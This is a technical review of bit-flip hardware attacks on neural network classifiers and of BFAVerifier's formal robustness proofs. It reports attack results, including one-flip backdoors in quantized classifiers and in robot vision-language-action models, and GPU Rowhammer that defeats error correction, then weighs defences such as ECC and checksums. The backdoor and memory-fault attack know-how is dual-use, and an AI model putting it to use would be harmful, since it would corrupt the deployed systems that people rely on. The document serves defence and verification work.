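| 2 | 2 | 39 / 1 / 0 | 38 / 2 / 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 39 / 1 / 0 | 37 / 3 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 / 0 / 8 | 25 / 1 / 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 22 / 3 / 15 | 21 / 2 / 17 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 / 2 / 16 | 19 / 3 / 18 |

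(The 8-bit entry for radius 0 and four flips means 39 proved, 1 refuted and none undecided.)

BFAVerifier proved 612 of the 720 tasks, refuted 20 and left 88 undecided, all at radius 4. The first stage alone supplied 592 of the proofs. It took 12 to 13 minutes per task at radius 0 and 34 to 36 minutes at the larger radii.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fewer bits make a network harder to attack. The 4-bit networks did have fewer refuted tasks, 7 compared with 13, but the undecided tasks outnumber both. The largest change a single bit flip can cause also isn't smaller at 4 bits, relative to the largest weight. Flipping the top bit moves a weight by 8 steps at 4 bits, where the largest weight is 7, and by 128 steps at 8 bits, where the largest is 127.

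Smaller classifiers did worse. BFAVerifier decided all 2,160 tasks on six architectures with 10 to 50 neurons per hidden layer. Many of the verdicts were refutations, although the paper describes them all as verifying the absence of attacks. In the one setting with published details (8 bits, one flip, unchanged pictures), BFAVerifier proved that no attack existed in 51 of 120 tasks and found an attack in the other 69.

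Results in that setting depended mostly on the network. Three of the six networks failed on all 20 images, two passed on all 20, and one passed on 11. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the network with five layers of 50 neurons always failed and the one with five layers of 30 always passed. Chance may explain much of it, because there was only one trained network per architecture and bit-width.

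A network can be vulnerable even when nearly all its parameters are safe, because an attacker needs only one unsafe parameter. One network with five layers of 50 neurons failed on every image, even though the first stage had proved 99.9% of its parameters safe. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the share of parameters proved safe was at least 98.0% for every property, yet BFAVerifier proved only 14 of 165 tasks and refuted 133.

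The list of undecided parameters is still useful because a developer can protect only those few. Even the full check is slow for larger networks. None of the tasks on networks with 512 or 1,024 neurons per layer finished within an hour, and one task on a network with three layers of 512 took about 14 hours.

### The models that attackers have reached

Published attacks work on classifiers far larger than those in the table. CoarseHammer, a method by Abumandour and colleagues, requires the network's architecture but not its weights, and it can use a flip anywhere in the vulnerable 32-bit tensors. When the researchers could place the flips freely, it reduced each of ten models to the accuracy of always guessing the most common class in at least 81.5% of runs. For each model, the successful runs used a median of at most 24 flips. On a real computer, the median attack reduced the accuracy of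 a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 from 96% to 21%. That network has 23.5 million parameters, about 180 times as many as the largest one in the table.

Unlike this attack, BFAVerifier's model gives biases the same bit-width as weights, which leaves out the most damaging flips, and it allows only one altered parameter. Allowing two would mean checking 8.4 billion pairs in the larger network from the table.

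A single flip can be enough to plant a backdoor, though. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, Li et al. (2025) did this in quantized classifiers for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and house numbers, including a vision transformer. The trigger worked on 98.9% of pictures on average, while accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't change. Such an attack fits the one-parameter model, but a robustness proof could still miss it because, as with other backdoors, the trigger usually lies outside the region the proof covers. Zhang and colleagues say their definition can express the absence of backdoors, but they didn't test this.

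One justification given for the one-parameter limit is *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need*, in which an attacker needs about one flip on average. But that attacker also helps train the model and releases a version that is easy to break, so the result applies more to dishonest suppliers than to networks from a trusted source.

Floating-point classifiers are at least as exposed as quantized ones. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, and one flip reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A drop that large would be consistent with a flipped exponent bit. SecurityBrief Asia lists AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3 as vulnerable.

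Besides weights and biases, attackers can alter the scales that convert integers back to real numbers. *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* does this to quantized vision transformers. Altering one scale changes every weight that uses it. *FlipVLA* (2026) plants backdoors in larger models that turn camera pictures and instructions into robot movements, with a success rate of 90.2% in one test. Random flips in the same test made the robot fail every task, with or without the trigger.

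Most image classifiers are convolutional, but BFAVerifier's experiments include no convolutional networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a fault changes the stored parameter, so a convolutional layer repeats the error everywhere it uses that weight. This doesn't add any flips to check, but Zhang and colleagues expect the bounds to be much looser.

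All of the Rowhammer attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the classifier. This is plausible on a shared server or a phone with many apps, but much less so on a closed camera. Random faults, such as memory cells stuck at 0 or 1, occur without an attacker. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) treats them as a separate reliability problem for small devices.

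### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that reveal and repair flips, whatever the size of the network. The common kind corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two. A toy version stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

- After one flip, 0001 is closer to 0000, and the memory repairs it.
- After two flips, 0011 is equally close to both, so the memory reports an error it can't repair.
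- After three flips, 0111 is closer to 1111, and the memory "repairs" it to the wrong value without any warning.

Codes used in practice add much less extra data. According to *GPUThor* (2026), Nvidia's workstation cards appear to use 2 extra bytes for every 32 bytes of data. An error that the card can't repair stops every running program until someone resets the card. This protects the classifier's answers but would be a serious failure in a moving vehicle.

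Error correction also has to be switched on. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that it slows these cards by up to 10%, and that two cloud providers leave it off by default. Nvidia had recommended it against Rowhammer, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that GPUThor defeated it on four models of card in August 2026. Earlier attacks had already defeated error correction in ordinary computer memory. Error correction remains a good defence against isolated random faults, because three flips in one block are then very unlikely.

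*SANAI* puts the extra bits inside the quantized weights, so it needs no additional memory. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the most damaging flips were concentrated in 1% of the weights. Protecting the layers that contain them, about a quarter of the model, kept performance at a reported 95.0% with 6% of all stored bits flipped. But writing the extra bits changes some weights slightly, so a bit-precise proof has to be done afterwards.

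### Integrity checks

A device can also compute a checksum of its weights and compare it with the value recorded when the classifier was verified. A cryptographic checksum detects practically any change, however many bits flipped, and it works for networks that no verifier can handle. If the two values match, the original proof still applies to the stored weights.

CoarseHammer alters the copy of the model in working memory, not the file, so checking the file when the device loads the model won't detect the attack. The device has to check the copy in memory repeatedly while it runs, and a flip can affect its answers until the next check. For a small classifier, a proof from BFAVerifier could provide assurance between checks against a single altered parameter.

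Defences that watch the classifier's behaviour did less well against CoarseHammer. Restricting the range of intermediate values made no difference, since 8-bit arithmetic already clips them to nearly the same limits. DeepDyve, which compares the classifier with a second model, flagged more than 96% of the inputs after an attack but couldn't restore the correct answers. A device with a clean copy of the weights could reload them after such an alarm.

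The biases are stored in small 32-bit tensors, so keeping spare copies of them takes little memory in most networks and removes the easiest target. The checksum should cover the biases and scales as well as the weights. It should also cover the program, because Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* that attackers can exploit flips in a classifier's compiled code, which defences that guard only the weights don't protect.
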